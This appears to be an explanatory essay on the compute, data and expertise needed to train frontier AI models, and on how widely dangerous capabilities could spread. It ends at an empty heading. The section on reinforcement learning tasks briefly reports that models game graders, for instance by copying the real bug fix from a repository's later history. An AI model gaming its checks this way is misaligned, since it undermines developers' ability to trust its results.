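# How hard strong AI is to build, and what that means for its spread

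## What it means for AI to be hard to build

An advanced AI model is software, but it takes far more to make than most software does. A competent programmer can write a computer virus alone on a laptop and copy it for free. Only a few organisations train frontier models, meaning those at or near the best capability of their time, and they do it in data centres with tens of thousands of specialised chips. Some people find this reassuring because, if these models turn out to be able to do great harm, only the few who can build them will have that ability. Others answer that better methods keep making the models cheaper to build, or that anyone who can get a copy of a model doesn't need to build one. The two sides disagree about proliferation, meaning how fast and how far a capability spreads to more actors, some of whom would misuse it or handle it carelessly.

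"Hard to build" refers to creating a model, which takes far more resources than running or copying it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, puts the need at 10,000 or even 100,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work). A model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few. That is more than an ordinary laptop has, but a small company can afford to buy the chips or rent them by the hour. Copying a model takes almost no resources, because a finished model is a set of files. The leading downloadable ones come to about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

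A virus is cheap on all three counts. The high cost of creating a frontier model holds back people who start from nothing, but does little to stop people who already have a finished copy. They are limited by the cost of running it, which rises with use. A developer's data centres run thousands of copies at once, and recent models also do better when they run for longer on a problem. A small group running a frontier model on eight chips has much less capacity than the company that made it, though one copy may be enough for some purposes.

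### How developers make a model

A model acquires its abilities through training, rather than having programmers write them in one by one. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes the field's many techniques as mostly ways of harnessing what comes out of the single, simpler process of training a program to predict a very large body of data.

*Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes how a model is trained. The model starts as a huge collection of numbers, called weights, with random values. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The training program compares those probabilities with the actual next token and shifts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. As this repeats over more text, the weights gradually absorb regularities that also help with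 text the model has never met. Training produces a file of these weights, and anyone with the file and suitable chips can run the model, a process called inference.

The number that training pushes down is the loss. For a single token it equals −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually appeared. A token rated at one half costs one bit, a token rated at one eighth costs three, and a token predicted with certainty costs nothing. The loss on a text of T tokens is the average:

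loss = (1/T) × Σ −log₂ p(token t, given all the tokens before it)

Perplexity is the same measure on another scale, two raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of eight means the model is as unsure, on average, as someone choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Developers measure loss on text kept out of the training data, so that memorising does not help. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that on one such set, drawn from OpenAI's own code, the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. Those figures cover one leading developer and do not show whether anyone else could now reach the same loss for less money.

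All of this is pretraining, the first stage. Later stages include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs. A checker scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. These stages matter a good deal. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, studied reasoning models whose weights anyone may download. At a fixed pretraining loss, their scores on a combined benchmark index still rose about 52% as fast as those of the best open models (95% interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to closed models. If it does, someone who already has a pretrained model may be able to improve it considerably without paying for pretraining again.

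Both stages use compute, which engineers count in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips, each running 10¹⁵ operations a second, would perform nearly 10²⁶ in a hundred days. A good gaming laptop, at perhaps 10¹³ a second, would need more than 250,000 years to do the same work.

Strong AI is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most intellectual work. (The philosopher John Searle used the phrase for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind.) Narrower systems may become dangerous before strong AI exists, so the dispute about spread is usually about particular capabilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping to make a biological weapon. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, distinguish these real-world capabilities from performance, their term for technical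 measures like loss. A developer can measure loss to several decimal places, but, as Barnett points out, nobody knows before training a system what it will be able to do. So nobody can say in advance how much compute a given dangerous capability requires.

### Easy nukes and hard ones

Before today's frontier models existed, writers on catastrophic risk were already asking how much people are protected by the difficulty of building dangerous technology. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) begins with the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction on a walk in 1933. Later work showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom then imagines a world in which anyone could release the energy of the atom by sending a current through a metal object between two sheets of glass.

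Secrecy would fail in that world, because other physicists would stumble on the same idea. Governments could close physics departments and confiscate glass and batteries, but there is too much of both to round up. Sooner or later a nihilist, an extortionist or someone merely curious would destroy a city, and others would do the same. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, people flee the cities and live under strict surveillance, where the penalties for owning banned materials include execution on the spot.

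In the story, the danger depends on how many people can build the weapon. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction whatever the penalty, a group he calls the "apocalyptic residual". If the figure is exactly one in a million and ten people drawn at random can build the weapon, the chance that any of them belongs to the group is about one in a hundred thousand. If ten million people can build it, the expected number in the group is ten. States and companies are not random draws, so this is a rough guide to them at best. How hard the weapon needs to be to build also depends on how much harm it can do. Bostrom suggests that most cities might well survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear device. If the same five could make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, he expects that civilisation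 would probably be destroyed within a few years.

Difficulty also tends to decrease over time. Bostrom allows that some dangerous technologies will at first require special equipment and expertise, and that several years might pass before an average person could master them. He values those years as a chance to put more lasting protection in place. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) offered a half-serious "Moore's Law of Mad Science", under which the IQ needed to destroy the Earth drops by one point every eighteen months. His main caveat was that even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to predict a date, because nobody knows what the minimum IQ is today. Forecasts about AI have the same problem, because one can measure how quickly training gets cheaper without knowing how far the price has to fall.

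The economist Robin Hanson doubts this trend exists. In a reply to Bostrom, also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he says many people in technology believe small groups can do ever more damage with bombs, germs or hacking, but he has yet to see a data series that shows this for any of them. His objection to the general claim is fair, and Yudkowsky's joke has no data to support it either. Data do exist for AI, but they measure the cost of training rather than how much harm anyone can do with the result. Heim and Pilz report, for example, that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

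### How far the nuclear comparison goes

The comparison with fissile material works fairly well for the creation of a frontier model. Uranium enrichment takes large plants that inspectors can find. High-end AI chips come from a small number of factories, and Barnett notes that most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, which governments could look for with satellite images and records of power infrastructure. Efficiency gains also have a nuclear counterpart. Bostrom would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, since any method that needs less energy or a smaller plant lowers a barrier to proliferation. Better training methods likewise lower the barrier to building AI. But a bomb needs kilograms of fissile material however cheaply someone can produce it, and nobody has found a comparable minimum for AI.

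Yudkowsky has been much less hopeful that scarcity will slow AI. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an interview with the journalist John Horgan, he imagined himself as a lawmaker and could think of no reasonable law that would delay AI for very long "on a planet where computers are already ubiquitous". On this view, computers are as easy to get as the glass and metal in Bostrom's story. Barnett treats advanced chips as scarcer, more like uranium, but agrees that control through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer GPU were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. They therefore disagree on a factual question, whether strong AI will keep needing scarce chips.

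The comparison with nuclear weapons fails because a model is easy to copy. A second bomb takes as much fissile material as the first, but copying a model takes only a disk drive. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years after the United States used the first ones. Spies helped, but by the account Bostrom relies on, the Soviet effort would have succeeded within another year or two without them. Secrecy was therefore a barrier for only a few years. The need for fissile material was a far better one. More than seventy years on, and with help from treaties, only nine states had nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knows, no non-state group has ever had one. Model weights are information, so once a model exists, they resemble the secret of how to build a bomb more than they resemble the uranium.

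Model weights are also harder to get rid of than a warhead. Ordinary training leaves many copies of the weights on many chips, along with saved versions from earlier in training. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. A government could destroy every copy of a model and still be unable to prove it to a rival.

### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting dangerous AI to stay in few hands runs as follows.

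1. A dangerous capability needs scarce inputs: compute, data and skilled people.
2. Few actors hold those inputs.
3. Nobody can get the capability without them.
4. The requirement falls slowly enough for others to prepare.

So the capability will not spread widely in the time it takes to get defences or controls working. The argument depends on all four premises. If one fails, the capability might still stay rare, but only because of law, luck or lack of interest.

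A dangerous model that was cheap to train would count against Premise 1. Heim and Pilz expect dangerous capabilities to appear first at the biggest spenders, but they concede a possible exception. Specialised models that predict how viral proteins interact with a host could help in making a bioweapon, and they may not take much compute. The premise could therefore hold for an AI that breaks into well-defended networks but not for a narrow biological tool, so each case needs its own evidence.

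The evidence on premise 2 is how many chips there are and who has them. Shares can mislead, because a small share of a very large total could be enough for one big training run. Barnett observes that most AI chips are in American data centres while the absolute number in smaller countries is growing rapidly, and smuggled chips may not appear in any formal record. Distributed training would also count against the premise if it advanced far enough for many small clusters in different places to train a frontier model together, because many small owners could then combine their chips to do what one large owner can.

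To refute premise 3, it is enough to find one clear case of an actor that cannot train a frontier model but runs one, or something just as dangerous. Such an actor might use weights that a developer released or that someone stole. A weaker developer might also train its own model on a stronger one's outputs, which is known as distillation. Higher training costs would not support the premise, because it is about copying, and a leaked file would be no harder to use if training became ten times as expensive.

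Premise 4 compares how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls with how fast people can prepare for that capability. In the estimates that Barnett collects, the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the low end, a training run that takes 10,000 chips today would take ten chips in a little over six years. At the high end, it would take about twenty months to reach that point. Six years might be enough to pass laws and stockpile vaccines, but twenty months probably would not be. Slow preparation would make the premise fail just as fast progress would, and the speed of preparation is likely to vary by field. Heim and Pilz think the leaders' stronger models could find software flaws before weaker models exploit them, but they warn that biotechnology may greatly favour the attacker. They also note that falling costs let the leaders do more with the same money,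 so a follower can reach a dangerous capability while still well behind the frontier.

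## The computing power a frontier model takes, and who has it

Compute is the easiest to count of the scarce inputs in the first premise, because it comes from physical chips. It is harder to find out how much compute a frontier model takes, because developers rarely publish the figure. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made a partial exception in December 2026, and its figure was lower than many outsiders had assumed.

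### What more compute buys

Developers spend heavily on compute because they can predict fairly well what it will do to the loss. In 2020 a group at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who both later helped to found Anthropic, trained language models of many sizes and compared the loss of each with the compute it had used. The results lay close to a simple curve, now called a scaling law:

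loss ≈ (C₀ / C)^α

Here C is the training compute, C₀ is a constant, and the exponent α is about 0.05, so ten times as much compute lowers the loss by only about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. Later versions of the formula add a constant for the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will write next.

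Nothing guarantees that the curve will continue. In an interview that Willison (2024) quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called scaling laws "empirical regularities" rather than laws of the universe. He said he would bet on them continuing but was not certain.

Small differences in loss go with large differences in ability, so an 11% cut from ten times the compute is a bigger gain than it may look. A Chinese account of Anthropic's disclosure, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives a loss of 0.313 for Claude 1, from March 2023, and 0.237 for Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic has released. That 24% drop separates an early chatbot from one of the best public models of late 2026. Compute explains only part of the improvement, since training methods also improved a great deal over the same period.

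Pretraining loss doesn't reflect most of what reinforcement learning adds. According to figures in 机器之心, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904. But o1 had much more reinforcement learning, and it scores 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks, compared with 127 for GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than either, 0.876, but scored only 137. A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to decide how to divide it between pretraining and the later stages.

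For pretraining, engineers estimate the bill with a rule of thumb:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A parameter is one of the model's weights. When the model predicts a token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weight then takes about four more operations. Many recent models use only some of their weights for any one token, and for these the rule counts only the weights used.

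Pluralis-8B is a small model that *Agora* (2026) describes, which volunteers trained together over the internet. It has 8.6 billion parameters and learned from 500 billion tokens, so its training took about

6 × (8.6 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.6 × 10²² FLOP

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is almost 4,000 times as large. A developer can use the same amount of computing power to train a bigger model or to train on more text, and the loss is lowest at some balance between the two. Developers often choose a smaller model and more text than this balance, because a smaller model costs less each time a customer uses it.

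### Anthropic's figure

Kaplan is now Anthropic's chief science officer. On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Several American laws use that number as a compute threshold. McCandlish, the company's chief architect, added in a post on X that many of the models took far less. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) pointed to a further clarification that the totals include reinforcement learning and other post-training.

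Anthropic gave no figures for individual models. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling, pointed out in a reply to backslashN that the exceptions to "most" could be the strongest models. Anthropic's statement is consistent with its Mythos and Fable models having used more than 10²⁶, and Nesov thinks Opus 5.5 probably did too. The Opus models below 10²⁶ would then be versions 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly 5.0.

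Nesov had earlier guessed that the Opus 4 series took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. After the disclosure, he instead assumed a model with 450 billion active parameters, trained on 60 tokens for each, or 27 trillion tokens in all. By the rule of six, that takes about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the new guess is right, a well-informed outsider's earlier estimate was about four times too high, and his numbers for the larger models could be off by as much.

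The compute needed to build a model is harder to count when that model learned from another. Nesov suggests that Opus 4.8 may have had extra pretraining that drew on the larger Mythos 5. If so, the compute for Opus 4.8 alone would understate what someone starting from scratch would need to make it.

Kaplan also thinks training methods are improving fast enough that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run, even with no limit on the pace of its internal research. This is one company's expectation, and Anthropic's own plans may not fit it. The company has delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, and Nesov guesses that the model will take 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, fifteen times Kaplan's figure.

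### The price of one run

The usual unit for AI hardware is the H100, a data-centre chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. On paper an H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision most developers have used for training. In a real run it spends much of its time waiting for data from its memory or from other chips, and 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second is a fair assumption. The cost of a 10²⁶ run follows by division:

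10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours

69 million chip-hours ÷ 2,400 hours ≈ 29,000 chips for 100 days

69 million chip-hours × $2 an hour ≈ $140 million

The price could easily be half or double that. An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on the more usual 16-bit ones, so a developer who can train at the lower precision might pay $70 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reported in May that the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30% that year, which would bring the bill to about $180 million. At $4 an hour it would be $280 million. The rent for a few chips is also an imperfect guide to the price of 29,000 wired together in one place, because few such clusters exist and their owners usually build them for a particular customer.

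An older figure from Anthropic is consistent with this arithmetic. In early 2025 the company told a writer, in a note that Willison (2025) reprinted, that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. It added that future models would be much bigger.

Hundreds of companies and most national governments could find the $140 million that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs at $2 an hour. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That quarter's spending would pay for about seventy such runs.

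Anthropic does not get all its compute at that price. According to 钛媒体's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), a brief on the company's filing, its third-quarter spending of $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure included $5 billion in short-term commitments, which cost considerably more than the same compute under multi-year contracts. The spending took 58% of revenue, up from 48% in the previous quarter. Revenue rose to $17 billion, but Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reported that the company returned to an operating loss.

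### What the rest of the money buys

Much of the rest goes to serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including about $2.7 billion on compute for inference and $4.1 billion on compute for research and development. OpenAI split its compute about equally between the two that year, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

Someone who wants a dangerous model for private use doesn't have to pay to serve customers. The $4.1 billion for research and development is harder to avoid, and it would pay for about 29 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. Even if Anthropic had trained ten models of that size in 2025, which is more than its comments on Sonnet 3.7 suggest, the runs would have used only a third of that money.

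Leading developers use most of their research compute for experiments. Epoch AI found that OpenAI used more of this compute for research and experiments in 2024 than for final training runs, and that other developers show the same pattern. A team with an idea for a better training method tries it on small models first, then on larger ones, and drops most ideas along the way. Other teams use models to write or filter training data. Large runs also go wrong when chips break, the loss jumps for no obvious reason, or a mixture of data turns out to be poor, and the developer then has to return to an earlier saved version or start again.

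*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes an accounting system for developers' compute. It includes two categories that are easy to forget: classifiers that check customers' use of a model for misuse, and idle hardware, such as spares, machines under repair and new racks not yet switched on. A developer pays for both, but neither makes its next model more capable.

The experiments are where a rival with little compute suffers most. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes the process as a combination of labour and compute. Researchers think of ideas and write the code to test them, and compute runs the tests. Neither is much use without the other. One version of this, which Tadepalli takes from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, is

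software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

By this formula, a group with the same researchers as a leading developer and a tenth of its research compute would improve its methods 35% as fast. With a hundredth of the compute, it would improve them about an eighth as fast. Nobody has measured the exponents precisely. The real gap could be wider, because a small group is unlikely to have equally good researchers, or narrower, because the formula assumes that each group has to find every improvement itself.

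A company that wants to lead therefore needs the whole research programme, which costs billions of dollars a year. A follower that knows a good recipe needs much less, perhaps one successful run, a few failed ones and some experiments to check the recipe on its own chips and data. At 10²⁶ FLOP that might come to a few hundred million dollars, which is more than a criminal gang or terrorist group could afford but well within the budget of a medium-sized state.

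According to 机器之心, Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data (training text that models write) and reinforcement learning use so much of it. If he is right that frontier models will not need runs above 10²⁶, the leaders' advantage will increasingly depend on knowing how to use compute rather than on being able to afford the run. That advantage is easier to lose, because a rival can copy a method without buying the chips it took to discover it.

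### Who has the chips

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them. Google designs its own, called TPUs, with the chip company Broadcom, and Amazon designs one called Trainium. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of these chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make. Each chip also needs stacks of very fast memory, known as HBM, which only three companies produce in quantity. Joining the memory to the processor takes a difficult packaging step.

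Memory and packaging, rather than the processors themselves, were the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025, according to the title of a short research note in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* series. A country that learned to make good processors would still have been short of finished chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider the supply chain so narrow that inspectors would do better to track chips from the factories than to search for secret data centres.

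A narrow supply chain can still produce a very large number of chips. According to the later notes in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, newly sold computing power has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs, with the combined computing power of two million H100s. Those chips could carry out nearly seventy 10²⁶-FLOP training runs at once.

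Epoch AI estimated how much compute the five largest frontier developers were using at the end of 2025. The last column of the table shows each estimate divided by 29,000, the number of chips that a 100-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 (90% interval) | 10²⁶ runs it could carry at once |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | 60 |
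| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55 million) | 55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72 million) | 41 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64 million) | 34 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70 million) | 21 |

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that all five developers accounted for less than half of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now SpaceXAI) together accounted for 20% to 30%. The range is wide partly because nobody knows how long chips take to enter service after leaving the factory. Chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by then. If chips take three months to install, about 16 million were running, and if they take six months, about 12 million.

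The leaders' share has probably grown since. In forecasts cited by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic each reach five or six gigawatts of data centres by the end of 2026, which would give them about four times the computing power they had a year earlier. Epoch expected the world total to roughly triple over the same period, so the two companies' combined share would rise from 15–20% to about 20–27%. They have also been taking compute from rivals. Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year.

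The second premise is well supported as a claim about the largest research programmes, but much weaker as a claim about who could carry out a single run of the size that Anthropic disclosed. About ten million H100-equivalents were running outside the five leading developers at the end of 2025. On the three-month assumption, that is enough for more than 300 simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, each using less than 0.2% of the world's total computing power. Most of these chips were doing other work, such as selecting social media posts and advertisements, running open-weight models, or generating images. Their owners could switch some of them to training a large model, though chips spread over many small sites would be hard to combine.

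The companies that use the most compute often do not own it. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. By Epoch's estimate, Google alone owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Renting makes it easier for a newcomer to start, because it doesn't have to build a data centre first. But a newcomer who wants 29,000 linked chips usually has to rent them from one of a few large companies, which will want to know who is paying.

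All five developers in the table belong to American companies, and, as Barnett observed, most AI chips are in American data centres. Export controls limit which chips Chinese companies can buy, and Chinese developers also have less money coming in. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading AI firms at about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together.

Ten percent is still a lot of money compared with the price of one training run. A tenth of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, without counting OpenAI's, would be $1.7 billion, enough for about twelve runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. Six firms have to share the Chinese revenue and spend part of it serving customers, but some of them could probably pay for a run of that size each year. They would find it much harder to match the thousands of experiments that an American rival can run around it. The American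 lead in compute may therefore slow the discovery of new methods in China more than it stops Chinese developers from training large models with methods they already know.

### Whether scattered chips can replace one large site

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish two ways of training one model on chips in different places. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates a run across several distant data centres. In decentralised training, many people contribute their own hardware, and no central body is in charge.

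Large companies already do distributed training. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5, though neither has disclosed how far apart the sites were. They do this mainly because it's often easier to find enough electricity in several places than in one. The largest runs in 2025 drew well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households.

The simplest method gives each site a full copy of the model and its own share of the data. Each site trains its copy, and the sites then combine their updates to keep the copies the same. An ordinary data centre does this at every step, over very fast cables. Newer methods let each site take many steps before synchronising, which can cut communication by a factor of up to 500. The startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with ten billion parameters, using chips on different continents that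 synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

For a well-funded organisation, this removes much of the need for one giant building. Scher and Thiergart worry that a government could break an agreement against large runs by linking sites of about 5,000 chips each. Six such sites would hold the 29,000 chips that a 10²⁶ run needs. Each would be easier to hide than a single large cluster, but the government would still have to get all 29,000 chips. Kryś and colleagues point out that the new methods change how people can use compute without reducing how much a model needs. The largest companies can also adopt any method that works well for small groups, and they have far more chips to use it on.

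Decentralised runs are still much smaller. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes what appears to be the largest so far, a model with 72 billion parameters, compared with 40 billion for the earlier Psyche Consilience. Anyone could join the run without approval, over an ordinary internet connection. On standard tests the model did about as well as centrally trained models of similar size, including one of Meta's LLaMA models, though differences in data and training recipes make the comparison loose. If it was trained on a trillion tokens, as INTELLECT-1 was, its training took about 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a two-hundredth of 10²⁶. With ten trillion tokens, it would still have taken only about one twenty-third of 10²⁶.

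Those participants needed powerful hardware, because a computer that trains a full copy of a 72-billion-parameter model must hold all of it in memory, which a gaming PC cannot do. *Agora* describes a system that avoids this requirement by splitting the model, so that each computer holds only a piece. No participant ever has the complete weights, so contributors cannot simply keep a copy of the finished model.

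The Pluralis-8B run shows how far this approach has to go. It took 40 days and 330 contributors, most of them with consumer GPUs. Its 2.6 × 10²² FLOP works out to an average of 7.5 × 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, about what 19 H100s would deliver in a good data centre. At the same rate per contributor, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days would need about half a million contributors. This figure is rough, since some contributors may have taken part only part of the time and later systems will probably waste less.

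Volunteers have built something nearly that big before. At its peak, Folding@home, a project that simulates how proteins fold, had about 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million ordinary processors. But protein simulations divide into pieces that computers can work on separately for hours, while every participant in a training run keeps changing the same model. Kryś and colleagues caution against converting directly between the two kinds of computing power. An effort to build a weapon with half a million volunteers would also be very public.

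Scattered chips may be useful sooner for reinforcement learning, because thousands of separate computers can run a model's attempts at tasks without exchanging data very often. A group that starts from an open-weight model could use borrowed chips this way. Early results are not impressive. INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model that Prime Intellect post-trained on scattered chips, seems to have done worse than the model it started from, and Kryś and colleagues could not tell whether the scattered hardware or a weakness in the reinforcement learning itself caused this.

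## Data, know-how and people

A group with 29,000 chips still needs training data and people who can keep a large run going. The first premise includes data and skilled people among the scarce inputs, alongside compute. Most of the text is easy to get, but good practice tasks for reinforcement learning cost more. Only a few thousand people have much experience training models at this scale.

### Text from the public web

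Pretraining relies mostly on web pages, and the non-profit Common Crawl gives away copies of billions of them. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, after allowing for quality and for how often a developer can usefully repeat the same text. The 90% interval is wide, from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If trends continued, they expected developers to be using the whole stock sometime between 2026 and 2032.

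Recent models with published figures use about a tenth of that or less. Reflection AI, an American company founded in 2024 by two former Google DeepMind researchers, released its first open-weight model, Beam, in November 2026. According to the company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, of which 13.7 trillion were unique. The rest were repeats of Reflection's best material, and the code was used 2.3 times on average.

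The leaders are likely to run short of text before anyone else does. Developers usually enlarge the model and the text together, so the number of tokens grows roughly with the square root of compute. Nesov's revised guess for Anthropic's Opus models was 27 trillion tokens at 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If his guess of 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the company's next model is right, the same balance would take

27 trillion × √(1.5 × 10²⁷ ÷ 7 × 10²⁵) ≈ 125 trillion tokens

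That is already above the low end of the estimate for the whole stock. Anthropic could repeat text or have models write more of it. A newcomer who aims for 10²⁶ FLOP or less doesn't have this problem.

Newcomers can also skip much of the work of collecting and cleaning data. Nvidia's large public pretraining datasets, called Nemotron, supplied about 70% of the 12.5 trillion tokens used to train the Korean model described in *Motif 3* (2026). SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company, trained its A.X K2 model on 8.2 trillion tokens. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the company used stronger open models to write some of the new training material, a form of distillation.

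A developer that wants better text than this has to do its own filtering, which is easy to get wrong. Reflection started with 245 billion web pages and had 97 billion left after deleting exact copies. It then sorted the pages by subject before filtering them further. Reflection found that the field's standard filters would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in the mathematics, code and science pages it had chosen to keep.

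### Text that costs money

Some good text is under copyright. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors about $1.5 billion, roughly $3,000 a book, for downloading some 500,000 books from pirate libraries. At around 130,000 tokens each, those books hold about 65 billion tokens, less than 0.3% of what Beam trained on. The payment settled a lawsuit over past copying, so it is a poor guide to what a licence would cost. Copyright also mainly burdens developers that a court can reach, since a secret state project could download the same books without paying.

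Private company records are another possible source of training data. In *No, AI hasn't run out of data*, OpenMined, which develops tools for using private data, points to AI firms that now help business customers connect models to their internal files. But a customer that lets a model read its files hasn't necessarily agreed to let the developer train on them.

Records of how people use a product are probably the hardest data for a newcomer to get. When a programmer accepts, corrects or deletes what an AI assistant wrote, the company that makes the assistant learns which answers worked. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, argues that companies that own both models and popular products can use such records to improve the next product, but does not measure how much they gain.

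SpaceX acquired a large collection of these records in August 2026, when it paid $60 billion for Cursor, which makes software for writing code with AI. In an Epoch AI newsletter based on interviews with 18 people about training tasks, Barber and Denain name Cursor as a company that can turn its users' data into tasks for reinforcement learning. SpaceX also got Cursor's staff, customers and revenue, so the price is weak evidence of what the data alone was worth.

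### Tasks and graders

Each task for reinforcement learning has a prompt, such as a request to fix a bug, and a grader, such as a set of tests that the repaired code must pass. The model works inside an environment, which might be a copy of a code repository or an imitation of a website. Developers used to rely mainly on mathematics and coding problems, but they now also want office tasks, such as filing an expense report or building a table in a spreadsheet.

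Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly quoted $200 to $2,000 a task, and occasionally $20,000 for a software task. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product like Slack can cost $300,000. Exclusive rights cost four or five times as much as shared ones. In September 2025 the press reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. General data contractors used to do some of this work. One of them, Scale AI, had more than $1.4 billion in revenue in 2024, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI.

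Good tasks are expensive because models find ways to cheat. A model asked to fix a bug may look through the repository's later history and copy the real fix. It then gets full marks and learns to look up answers. A task also has to be the right difficulty for the model being trained. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, there are no better and worse attempts to compare, so developers want at least two or three successes in a hundred attempts. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. A library of tasks therefore becomes less useful as the model improves, though tasks that are too easy for a leading developer's model may still suit a follower's.

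Reflection collected several million tasks for Beam and kept nearly a million. At $200 to $2,000 each, a million tasks would cost between $200 million and $2 billion, more than the roughly $140 million cost of a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Reflection almost certainly paid much less. It found that vendors' tasks were good but expensive and that free ones needed heavy filtering, so it built software to generate its own.

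The compute figures help explain that choice. The main reinforcement learning run took four weeks on 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or about seven million chip-hours. Assuming a GB300 rents for $5 an hour, the run cost $35 million, or about $35 a task. It would make little sense to pay $2,000 for a task and then spend $35 training on it. The calculation is different for the largest developers, because their training uses about $2,400 of compute per task, according to an estimate by Mechanize, a startup that builds environments.

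### What a written recipe leaves out

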